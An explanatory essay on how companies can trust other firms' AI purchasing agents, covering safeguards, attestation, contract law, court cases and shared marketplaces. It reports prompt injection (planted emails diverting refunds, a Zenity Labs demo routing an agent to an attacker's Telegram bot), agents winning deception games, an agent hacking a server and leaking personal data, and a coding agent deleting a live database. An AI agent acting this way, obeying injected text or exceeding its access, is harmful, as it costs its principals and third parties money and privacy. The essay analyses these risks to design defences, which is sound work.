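The supplier can deal with the revocation much more simply by waiting until the next morning to cut any metal. It then hears about the withdrawal with almost a day to spare, and the two companies are arguing about a booking that it can still cancel. One day makes little difference to an order with a six-week delivery time. A delay helps only if somebody might notice a problem in the meantime, so the supplier should also notify a person at the buyer, using contact details it already has.

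The supplier can also divide the work by how easily it can undo each step. It can cancel a reservation for machine time and use ordinary sheet steel for another customer, but it can't undo cutting a bracket. The refund is even easier to handle, because the supplier owes the buyer $40,000 and the buyer has just ordered $40,000 worth of parts. The supplier could offer to credit the refund against the order instead of sending money to a new account.

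Caps limit the damage from harmful actions that pass the checks. A supplier might accept up to $5,000 of custom work a day from any one customer's agent without involving a person. The cap has to apply to the day's total, or an agent could split a large order into small ones. Even then, if 50 customers use the same purchasing software and one trick fools every copy, the supplier could accept $250,000 of bad orders in a day. It would need a second cap on the combined orders from each software product. Attestation would be useful here, because the supplier would have to know which product each customer uses.

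Staged release would suit the brackets well. In the earlier example, the supplier earned $4,000 on a good order and lost $30,000 if the buyer rejected it, so it broke even when the chance of rejection was about 12%. Now suppose it makes 80 brackets first and waits for the buyer's engineers to approve them. A rejection at that point costs $3,000, and setting up the machines again for the other 720 costs $500. If the engineers catch every bad order, the supplier breaks even at a rejection chance of

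3,500 ÷ (3,500 + 3,000) ≈ 54%.

For a reliable customer, though, the second set-up is mostly a waste of money. With these figures, making a sample first is worthwhile only if more than about 1.8% of orders would otherwise end in rejection. The supplier therefore still has to judge the customer, but a rough estimate of the chance of rejection is enough. A sample also doesn't protect the supplier from a buyer that approves it and then doesn't pay for the rest, so the supplier needs a deposit for that risk.

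Human confirmation fits best just before a step that is hard to undo. Hu and Rong would reserve it for exceptions in most high-stakes work and require it where lives are at risk. The person should see the order itself, including the drawing revision and quantity, because a prompt with only "approve agent request?" gives them nothing to judge.

Nguyen and Husain measured two limits of this kind. When the receiving organisation let other organisations' agents read its records but not change them, the share of attempted changes it stopped rose from 15% to 71%. A rule against processing the same transfer twice raised the share of repeats stopped from 15% to 75%. Neither limit stopped every attempt, because a rule applies only when the agent takes the exact action it describes. For example, some models left the transaction number out of the record, so the rule had nothing to match. The agents'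 success on ordinary tasks barely changed, at 91% without the checks and 92% with them, although there were only six such tasks.

### What the buyer will not show

The buyer has good reasons to keep its evidence private. Its agent's prompt may contain its negotiating strategy, and the emails about the drawing may mention customers, rival quotes or the $45,000 spending cap.

Selective disclosure is the usual reply. In Li and Xia's design, the buyer would give the supplier a view of the record made for one audience and purpose, with a list of what the view omits. To show that the drawing revision was current, the buyer might disclose one line of the engineers' register and withhold the emails. If it had sent the supplier a hash of the full log at the time, it could later prove that the line came from that log and that it hadn't rewritten the log since.

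The buyer could still have left something out of the original log. Li and Xia accept this, and also that a view can reveal more than the buyer wants to share but less than the supplier needs to decide. If the two companies can't agree, the supplier has to fall back on its own limits.

Hashes can also leak information. If the supplier knows the standard text of a prompt and lacks only the spending cap, it can try every likely amount until the hash matches. Mixing a secret random value into the text before hashing prevents this.

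*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps even more of the agent private. The system runs a guardrail, software that screens an agent's messages and actions, in a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The guardrail's code is public, but the developer loads the agent and its prompt privately. The hardware then signs a report that this guardrail ran before this response. The researchers simulated tampering with the guardrail, the report and the response, and the checks caught every attempt.

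A buyer could use a similar program to prove that it compared each order with the engineers' register, without showing anyone the register. The supplier would still depend on the buyer to keep the register correct. A guardrail can also run perfectly and still miss things. In this test, the one that screened for unsafe content caught only 54% of it, and because the code is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting around the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their system as proof of safety.

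### Checks that anyone can repeat

Some disputes would be easier to settle if neither company had to take the other's word for the result of a check. In *Trust Without Trusting*, a paper from the company behind the MolTrust identity system, Kroehl (2026) proposes recomputable checks, which anyone with the same inputs can run again to get the same answer. His sample authorisation includes a maximum value per transaction, a limit of 20 requests an hour and permitted hours of 08:00 to 20:00. The buyer and supplier can each use simple arithmetic to check whether a $40,000 order placed at 10:04 falls within such limits, so they should be able to resolve any disagreement about it quickly.

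Kroehl's larger aim is to let members of a marketplace or consortium check that whoever runs it follows its published admission rules. His test has five conditions, including a 31-day waiting period, a minimum number of participants spread across independent groups, and caps on the influence of any participant or group. These mostly measure how widely and evenly participants have adopted the scheme. It isn't clear how meeting them would show that a marketplace treated a particular agent fairly.

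MolTrust has been running since March 2026 and had only dozens of agents as of June. The network-wide scheme is still a design, demonstrable on a test network. It would need 101 qualified participants in at least four groups before its results counted, and some of the software it needs doesn't exist yet.

Recomputation helps much less with the agent's own decision. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running the same model on the same emails may produce a different order. Sokolov notes that repeating the exact output would require the settings and the state of the random number generator, and even then small differences in how computers round numbers could change the result. The buyer would also have to hand over the emails. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation followed its rules without revealing the inputs, but Jin and colleagues think checking properties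 of AI models this way takes too much computation to be practical.

### The cost of checking

The computing can be fast and inexpensive. Nguyen and Husain's checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request, excluding the time to send anything between companies. Jin and colleagues found that their agent took 25% to 38% longer to respond inside the trusted hardware, and that the server cost 18.5 times as much, rising from about 1 cent to 19 cents per hour. That increase might matter to someone selling answers for a fraction of a cent, but it is unlikely to matter to someone ordering $40,000 worth of brackets.

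People's time costs more. Li and Xia list the work of protecting keys, agreeing on formats, storing old status records, and staffing a contact for incidents and disputes, but give no figures. Smaller companies may not have anyone to do this work. The buyer would also do much of the work of producing evidence, while the supplier would gain most of the protection. A supplier that wants the evidence may have to offer something in return, perhaps a smaller deposit or an earlier start on orders that come with it.

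## The case for relying on the organisation behind the agent

If a buyer's purchasing clerk orders 800 brackets from an old drawing, the buyer pays for them and decides how to deal with the clerk. Some people think the supplier can treat the buyer's AI agent the same way. On this view, the supplier doesn't need to know the model, the prompt or the emails, as long as a company it can find will honour the order or pay for the damage.

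This also puts the cost of mistakes on the buyer. The buyer chose the agent, set its limits and can read its logs, so it can usually prevent a wrong order more cheaply than the supplier can detect one. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A buyer that pays for its agent's mistakes has a good reason to look up the current drawing before it orders.

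### What recovery does to the supplier's risk

The supplier in the earlier example earned $4,000 on a good order and lost $30,000 on a rejected one, so it could tolerate a 12% chance of rejection. If it can recover an average of R dollars from somebody after a rejection, the break-even chance rises to

p = 4,000 ÷ (34,000 − R).

The table compares some ways of recovering the money, using invented figures. The legal claim costs $8,000 to bring. The supplier has a 70% chance of winning and, if it wins, an 80% chance of collecting. The insurance costs $600 per order, whether or not anything goes wrong.

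| Arrangement | Average loss on a rejected order | Break-even chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | $30,000 | 12% |
| A legal claim against the buyer | $21,200 | 16% |
| A $15,000 deposit that the supplier can keep | $15,000 | 21% |
| The supplier's own insurance, which pays all but the first $5,000 | $5,600 | 38% |
| A bank guarantee that pays $30,000 on demand | None | Any |

A legal right alone gives the supplier little protection. The deposit and the guarantee work better because the supplier has the money, or a bank's promise of it, before any dispute starts. But some prediction is still necessary. A bank will want to know whether the buyer can repay it, and an insurer has to estimate how often agents place bad orders before it can set a premium.

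With escrow, a third party holds the payment until a condition is met, and the supplier's protection depends on that condition. If the money goes to the supplier once an inspector confirms that the brackets match the order, the supplier gets paid even if the order was a mistake. If the buyer has to accept the delivery first, it can refuse brackets made to the wrong drawing, so the supplier is protected only from a buyer that runs out of money.

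### Whose order it is

All of this assumes that the buyer can't disown the order by blaming its software. American law had an answer long before language models in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts this rule in the same words.

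The official comments on the Act call an electronic agent a tool and make whoever uses it generally responsible for the results. Their example, a carmaker's computer sending an order to a supplier's computer, is close to the bracket order. If the supplier can attribute the signature to the buyer, the order is the buyer's too, unless the buyer establishes fraud, forgery or some other reason to invalidate it.

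But the Act applies only to parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and their contract and other law determine the effect of an order. Its drafters assumed that an electronic agent could do only what its programming allowed, but they foresaw software that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition.

Under the Act, the supplier can also lose an order by skipping an agreed error check. Suppose the two companies agree that the supplier's software will query any order for more than twice the usual quantity, but the supplier has switched the check off. If the agent then orders 8,000 brackets instead of 800, the buyer can avoid the order, provided it followed its side of the procedure, because the check would have caught the error. Without an agreed procedure, the ordinary law of mistake applies. A more generous rule lets individuals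 undo mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it doesn't cover the agent's own errors.

The newer *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) was adopted by the United Nations commission on trade law in July 2024 and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unlike the American Act, it expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they don't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising result alone does not change that. To identify this person, a court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

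UNCITRAL is careful to separate attribution from liability. It also offers countries an optional article on unexpected actions, under which the supplier could not rely on an order if two things were true:

- The buyer could not reasonably have expected its agent to place the order.
- The supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

According to the guide to the Model Law, this article extends to interference by third parties, which seems to include a planted email. A normal-looking order for 800 brackets would probably stand, because the supplier had no reason to doubt it, but an order for 80,000 probably would not. The supplier would be in a weaker position over the refund, because thieves have used fake requests to change bank details for years and a court might well decide that the supplier should have suspected one.

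If a supplier's own software flags a request as suspicious and the supplier goes ahead anyway, the flag can be used against it as evidence that it should have known something was wrong.

### A tool or a clerk

The buyer is responsible for ordinary orders whether the agent is treated as a tool or like a clerk, but the two views can lead to different results when the agent exceeds its instructions. If the agent is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, and the buyer answers for having used it. If it is treated like a clerk, the buyer's responsibility depends on what the agent was entitled to do.

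*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article about customer-service chatbots, explains that agency law distinguishes actual authority, which is what the principal has allowed, from apparent authority, which depends on what the principal has led a reasonable outsider to believe. If the buyer introduces the agent as the one that orders its parts, the supplier can reasonably assume that the agent may order brackets, whatever the employee privately told the agent about delivery times.

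Narrow credentials complicate this for the supplier. If the delegation allows $40,000 and the agent orders $60,000 worth of brackets, the supplier can hardly claim that it believed the agent had permission, because it has the limit in writing. A precise delegation therefore protects the buyer both by blocking bad orders and by making it harder for the supplier to enforce any that get through.

The buyer may still adopt the order afterwards. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) notes that a court might ask whether the customer ratified what an agent did without authority. A buyer that bolts the brackets onto its machines and then refuses to pay would have a weak case.

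### Settling it in the contract

Companies that trade regularly can settle this in their contracts instead of leaving it to a court. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses based on the UNCITRAL text. The May draft is part of a joint project between UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute, but the Institute has not adopted it.

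The contract can list the systems that each company may use, or set technical requirements for them. Each company then promises that it is using a permitted system with suitable settings. If the buyer switches to an unlisted agent, the contract could treat the switch as a breach, or it could hold the buyer to the agent's orders and require the buyer to cover the supplier's losses. The clauses would also let the companies exclude such orders from the contract entirely, which would protect the supplier much less.

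For permitted systems, the company that uses the agent normally bears the legal effects of the agent's actions. It is harder to say what happens after an "unexpected outcome", which the draft defines in three ways. The outcome could fall outside limits written in the contract, be something the parties could not reasonably have expected, or depart from settings the user chose.

The last definition could be expensive for the supplier. The employee's private $45,000 cap might count as one of the buyer's settings. If so, the draft clause that automatically releases a buyer from unexpected outcomes could leave the supplier with the loss on a $46,000 order because of a limit it had never seen. The supplier would be better off with limits that appear in the contract and with another of the draft's options, under which the buyer stays bound unless it objects promptly, which should mean before anyone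 cuts the metal.

One option lets the buyer either reject an unexpected order or keep it. This could give the buyer a free bet on the price of steel. If the price falls after the order, the buyer can reject the brackets as a mistake and buy elsewhere, and if it rises, the buyer can keep them. A short deadline would limit this.

### What courts have decided

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is a widely cited early case. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But a page linked from that answer ruled out applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

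Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

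The decision is good evidence that blaming the software is a poor defence. It is much weaker evidence about the bracket order, because the tribunal decided a claim for careless misinformation, and the chatbot hadn't bought anything or exceeded a spending limit.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached what looks like the opposite result at the turn of 2026. A chatbot invented a university campus and then promised its user compensation (¥100,000, according to the law firm Gowling WLG) if it was wrong. The user sued for nearly ¥10,000 and lost. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that the AI could not by itself make a legally binding statement of intent and that its developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. Song and Wang add that the developer had met its duty of care by using common methods to improve accuracy and by warning users about errors. Neither side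 appealed.

The two decisions are fairly easy to reconcile. Air Canada put its chatbot on its own site to tell customers about its fares, while the Chinese developer offered a general source of information and never set it up to promise money. A purchasing agent is more like the airline's chatbot because the buyer deploys it to make commitments. A supplier in China would still be wise to get the buyer's written confirmation that the agent may place orders on the buyer's behalf.

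The most important recent decision in the United States concerns a shopping agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can buy things through a customer's Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court ordered a temporary halt in March, on the ground that customers' permission could not replace Amazon's. The CFAA is the federal law against computer hacking.

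The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that order on 4 August. The judges held that the assistant was a tool and that its user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They reached the same conclusion under a similar Californian law, but expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the same page, thinks a software company that does more to help its users could still cross an undefined line and become responsible.

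This supports looking to the user first, but it doesn't show that the user must pay for everything the agent buys. None of the three cases involved an agent that placed a business order its principal did not want.

Legislators have mostly concentrated on more dramatic failures. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October. It would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack other systems. The bill is not law, and this liability would not apply when an agent simply orders the wrong brackets.

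### Cards and insurance

For small purchases, payment card rules may matter more than the courts. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted by Biometric Update, says that legal protection against agents' fraudulent online purchases currently comes from credit card regulations. US law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by somebody with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. So a customer who gave an agent a card and got the wrong shoes may struggle to show that the purchase was unauthorised. The law firm FBT Gibbons lists who pays for such a purchase as an open question.

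If the customer disputes the charge and wins, the card issuer returns the money through a chargeback, usually at the merchant's expense. This protection makes cards attractive to buyers, but a merchant that followed the agent's instructions exactly can still bear the loss.

Card networks are building systems that give better evidence of what customers authorised. The trade news site Forkast reports that in June Mastercard launched a system tying each agent to a verified principal and to spending limits. It also reports that Visa's agent programme has more than 100 partners. Records of what a customer authorised could help a merchant fight a chargeback, but only if the dispute rules give them enough weight.

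Insurance is also at an early stage. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes cover that Lloyd's of London launched in May 2025 through the startup Armilla. It pays for court claims when a customer or another outsider sues a business over harm from an AI product that performed badly. A buyer with this cover may be better able to compensate the supplier, but only if the policy covers the supplier's claim, and it may not cover a debt for unwanted brackets.

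Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurers' caution is understandable, because companies that use the same flawed agent could all claim at once. A supplier that hears "we're insured" should ask to see the exclusions and the limit, and find out whether other claims could use up that limit first.

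### When paying is not enough

The obvious weakness is that the seller may be unable to collect, because the buyer could be a shell company, go bankrupt, or be in a country whose courts will not help. Exporters have long handled this risk by asking for payment in advance or using a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay when it receives documents such as proof of shipment. They also write arbitration clauses, because more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. These tools work for agents too, though they are expensive for a new buyer with little cash, and an award cannot be collected from a company with no assets.

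For an order, the supplier has to show only that the order was the buyer's and that the contract or the law makes the buyer pay. It doesn't have to show why the agent chose the wrong drawing. If the buyer claims that its agent behaved unexpectedly, the buyer has the logs and a reason to produce them. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada disputed the amount of the reduced fare but offered no evidence of a different one. The tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure.

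Claims that depend on carelessness are harder to prove because the supplier would have to show what precautions the buyer took, and the buyer holds those records. UNCITRAL considered requiring companies to disclose information about their automated systems, such as operating logs, but left this to other laws. The supplier can use the contract to require the buyer to keep and share logs, but this won't guarantee that the records are complete.

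Small losses often go unrecovered. With the invented costs in the table, suing makes sense only when the loss is above about $14,300. Moffatt used a cheap tribunal without a lawyer, and it still took about 15 months to get from the first refund request to an award of C$812 in total. Regular trading partners can avoid most of this expense and delay by agreeing to credit small errors automatically, but that is harder for strangers who deal with each other once.

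Some harm also can't be undone with money. If the price list reaches a competitor, the supplier can't make the competitor forget it, and may never be able to prove how many sales it lost. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, tried to fix a login problem and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database. In a case like that, a recent backup is much more useful than a right to compensation. For actions that could cause such harm, the better defenders of this view accept that the relying party should also limit what the agent can do.

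People outside the contract are in the weakest position, because they never had a chance to ask for a deposit. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group in Singapore. A woman's assistant agent is supposed to book her a class at midnight, but the server holding her data is down. The agent hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. Those people have no agreement with her, and the company that built the model has never heard of the company whose server the agent attacked.

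People harmed by an agent may have a claim under tort or data protection law, but they would have to work out whom to sue. Cars once raised a similar problem, so many countries required drivers to insure against injuring strangers. Countries could require similar insurance for the riskier agents, if insurers are willing to sell it.

### Whether the loss reaches whoever could have prevented it

In an earlier example, the buyer's software company switched language models and the agent started rounding quantities up. Suppose the buyer pays for $800 worth of extra brackets as a result. The supplier is satisfied, but the software company, which was probably in the best position to catch the flaw, hasn't lost anything yet.

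The buyer may have trouble passing the cost on. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, an article on British contracts, finds that suppliers of agents typically exclude responsibility for what the agents produce. They may promise reasonable care in developing the software, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will order the right quantity. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The UNCITRAL text neither creates nor affects any claim the buyer may have against a software company.

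A buyer can still test each update, demand better terms or choose another product. A large manufacturer may have enough bargaining power for this to work. But if the same update costs fifty small buyers $800 each, the total is $40,000 and none of them has a loss worth suing over. The software company may learn about the flaw from complaints, but these give it much less incentive to fix the flaw than having to pay for the losses would.

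Sometimes it isn't clear who should pay for a loss. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents, which no single organisation's controls can fully cover. In the case of the stolen refund, the buyer could have kept its agent from handling bank details, and the supplier could have made one phone call. If the thief has disappeared, making the buyer pay because it owns the agent might leave the supplier with too little reason to make that call.

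The case for relying on the organisation is most convincing for orders between solvent companies with a contract, where the buyer can both pay for a mistake and prevent the next one. In other situations, it depends on how often losses fall on whoever could have prevented them. Companies usually settle disputes over these losses privately, so outsiders rarely learn who paid.

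## The case for keeping agents under shared rules

The buyer and supplier could avoid many arguments about who pays by agreeing on rules before their agents deal with each other, or by joining a marketplace that already has rules. More cautious people think that companies should keep their agents inside such arrangements for now, and that the supplier should refuse an agent from outside or let it do very little, even if its credentials are in order.

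Reid and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this view most fully, but they leave each organisation to decide where its agents should operate.

### Three settings

They divide agent systems into three settings, according to how much common governance any two of the agents can count on.

| Setting | Who makes the rules | Basis of trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The owner of all the agents | Direct knowledge of each agent | The buyer's agent orders brackets from the buyer's own machine shop |
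| Several organisations under an agreed framework | The members together, or a go-between such as a marketplace | The agreement that binds them | The buyer and supplier belong to the same parts marketplace |
| Open environment | Nobody with authority over everyone, though some may follow voluntary standards | Checks on each interaction, or else inference from behaviour | An unknown company's agent finds the supplier's website and places an order |

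A company's decisions determine which setting it is in, but it can move into a riskier one by accident. Suppose a supplier builds a sales agent to answer customers' questions and tests it only with people. Then one customer starts using an agent to ask the questions, so the supplier's agent is now dealing with another company's agent, which the supplier has not tested. If that customer has accepted the supplier's terms and can be trusted to keep them, Reid and colleagues would count this as a framework. Otherwise, the supplier is in the open environment.

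They conclude that, without trustworthy public infrastructure, nobody in the open environment can reliably tell whether a counterparty is trustworthy. The supplier would have to judge by behaviour, but observing it takes several dealings, and a patient attacker can fake it. They cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the rest. Agents in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, although the two sides are roughly even when competent humans play. This is weak evidence about suppliers, because they can look at paid invoices as well as conversation.

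Reid and colleagues compare the infrastructure that agents lack to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates behind secure web addresses and made them nearly universal. The comparison is useful, but Let's Encrypt only checks that somebody controls a web address, which a fraudster can do too. With a similar service for agents, a supplier would learn whose agent had arrived but would still have to decide whether to trust it. Reid and colleagues also want ways to verify other claims, such as whether a buyer has enough money, and reputation systems that resist fake identities and encourage people to report bad experiences. In August 2026 they knew of no working reputation system that did either.

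Their conclusion doesn't rule out trade with strangers, because the supplier can sometimes manage without knowing whether a buyer is trustworthy. For the brackets, a large enough deposit would be sufficient. Reid and colleagues also accept that a company can operate in the open if it assumes every counterparty may be hostile and tightly restricts its own agents. Those agents can give standard quotes or process forms, but they can't do much of the flexible work that makes agents attractive.

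### Inside a marketplace

A shared framework consists of an agreement that members sign and technical systems they all use. To see what this would add, suppose the buyer and supplier join a marketplace for machined parts.

Each company has to prove who it is, register its agents and accept the rules before it can trade on the marketplace. The marketplace can also set conditions for the agents, such as requiring a person to approve orders above $25,000. The supplier no longer has to investigate every new buyer from scratch, but it now depends on how carefully the marketplace checks them.

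The rules define terms such as "place order", "delivery" and "authorise payment". In this marketplace, "place order" might mean making an offer that becomes binding at noon the next day, and "delivery" might mean the parts' arrival at the buyer's plant. The marketplace's software can reject an order that doesn't specify a drawing revision, but it can't check whether the revision is the right one.

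Members also test their agents together in a copy of the marketplace that uses no real money. The testers could supply outdated drawings, or have one company's agent quote in boxes while another's orders in single pieces. Neither company could do this as well alone, because it would have to build an imitation of the other's agent and guess how it behaves.

Before an order becomes binding, both agents send a summary of the terms in a fixed format, and a delay gives people time to object. Reid and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, somebody corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A last check with the company would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company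 a chance to withdraw.

The marketplace can also see patterns that no single member can. If 500 buyers each change banks about once every five years, roughly two will do so in a typical week. Suppose that agents for seven different buyers ask to change bank accounts in one morning because the same planted email fooled the same purchasing software. Each request looks plausible to the supplier that receives it, but the marketplace can see all seven and freeze all account changes until somebody telephones the buyers. It can then suspend that software for everyone. Banks have tried pooling information in a similar way. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks worked together to detect fraud by sharing patterns instead of customers' data.

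Members agree in advance on who will decide disputes, what evidence counts and how long a company has to cancel. These terms build on the remedies that two companies could arrange by contract, but a new member gets them without negotiating with every other member.

Supporters of shared rules can point to air travel, as Reid and colleagues do. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries work within the framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Governments began building that framework in 1944 and can ground an airline that ignores it, whereas a parts marketplace has much less power over its members. Reid and colleagues present the marketplace's likely controls as options and did not measure how well any of them work, so we can only guess how much the supplier would save by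 joining.

### How cautious organisations behave

Many companies already act on this view. Reid and colleagues found that the organisations they consulted mostly used agents for internal work, where a person or a program could check the results. The agents that dealt with outsiders usually had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering customers according to a handbook. Many of the more ambitious systems never get beyond experiments, because the people who assess risk won't approve behaviour that they can't describe in advance.

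National cyber agencies have also called for care. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in 2026 with partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Reid and colleagues recommend it as guidance on governing single agents, which an organisation needs before it connects them.

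Amazon has gone as far as blocking outside agents. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and send emails. Bishop (2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to exclude Amazon's site from it (*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who tried to use Muse on the site saw a warning that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions the customers had agreed to, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*.

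According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon complains that Meta never asked for access, that its AI shopper, Muse, does not identify itself and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Muse can also open account pages and order histories when a customer tells it to. Meta replies that it keeps passwords in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. It also says that Muse asks customers to confirm sensitive actions and that a separate monitoring agent approves anything Muse sends online. The two companies were still talking in September, and Amazon would not comment on possible legal action.

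Meta's reply deals with only part of the complaint. Its safeguards may well protect customers, but Amazon can't inspect them, and they don't help Amazon tell an agent from a person. Amazon's terms require agents to include a short piece of identifying text in their web requests. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares this to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door, because anyone could copy the text. The text would still help Amazon tell honest agents from people. But TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports that Amazon does not let any outside agents into its store, so an honest agent has little reason to declare itself.

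### The Perplexity case

Amazon and Perplexity have been in court since November 2025. Amazon accuses Perplexity of secretly entering customers' private accounts through the assistant in its Comet browser. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also says Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

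For Perplexity, the case is about customers' freedom to choose their own software. It calls the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep Comet away because agents don't have eyes to see Amazon's advertising (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the browser maker Mozilla were among the organisations that supported Perplexity's appeal (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*).

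Amazon earns money from advertising and runs its own shopping agents, so it would gain from keeping rival agents out even if they were safe. But a shop has to deal with the consequences when software misuses a customer's account, and it can't prepare for an agent that pretends to be a person.

Perplexity won its appeal in August, and the appeals court left that ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By 1 December, a judge had cut back the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal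 Bid*, 2026). No court has yet decided the case as a whole.

According to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, the August ruling did not stop Amazon from blocking agents that breach its terms. Amazon blocked Muse less than two months later. So a platform may still be able to keep an agent out by technical means even if a court won't.

### What closed systems cost

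These disputes show why some people distrust the cautious view. Whoever runs a marketplace can cite safety as a reason to exclude competitors, and outsiders may struggle to tell when the reason is genuine. Reid and colleagues offer little help with this, because they deliberately leave market failures out of their analysis. They treat a platform that introduces its own agents as just another participant, even though it can write the rules and suspend its rivals.

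Amazon's own conduct is mixed. It says its feature for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so it follows the identification rule it wants Meta to follow. However, it faults Meta for not asking permission first, while its own opt-out leaves brands to object. Amazon could fairly answer that it did object to Muse and that Meta carried on anyway.

Closed systems also give up some benefits of open exchange. If the buyer's agent may deal only with marketplace members, it will never find the small outside workshop that makes the same brackets for $34,000. When the appeals court lifted the order against Perplexity, it warned that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports. If every large site makes its own rules, developers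 have to adapt their agents to each one, which is easier for Meta than for a company of ten people. Even membership doesn't guarantee that agents can work together. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built with different vendors' tools may not be able to use the same identity systems.

Membership also doesn't ensure that the agents behave well towards customers. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those programs were not language models and could not communicate directly. Agents in a parts marketplace might likewise learn that cutting prices only leads their rivals to do the same. The buyer could then pay too much for brackets even if every agent had a verified owner and a spotless record.

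An agent can also be led outside the shared rules. The supplier's agent might send the buyer's agent a link and offer a 3% discount for finishing the order on the supplier's own website. The supplier could be honest and only want to avoid the marketplace's fee, but the order would lose its cooling-off period and its arbitrator. An attacker could make the same offer. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security researchers Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. The buyer can limit this risk by letting its agent connect only to approved addresses, but must then keep the list up to date.

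Defenders of shared rules reply that a system can start closed and open up once its rules are known to work. Payment cards are their best example. Bank of America launched its BankAmericard in California in 1958 and lost heavily to fraud and unpaid bills. It began licensing the card to other banks in 1966, and in 1970 handed control to a company owned by the member banks, which later became Visa. Shops could accept cards from strangers because the network had rules about who paid when something went wrong. Much later, firms such as Square let market traders accept cards by handling the checks and taking on some of the risk.

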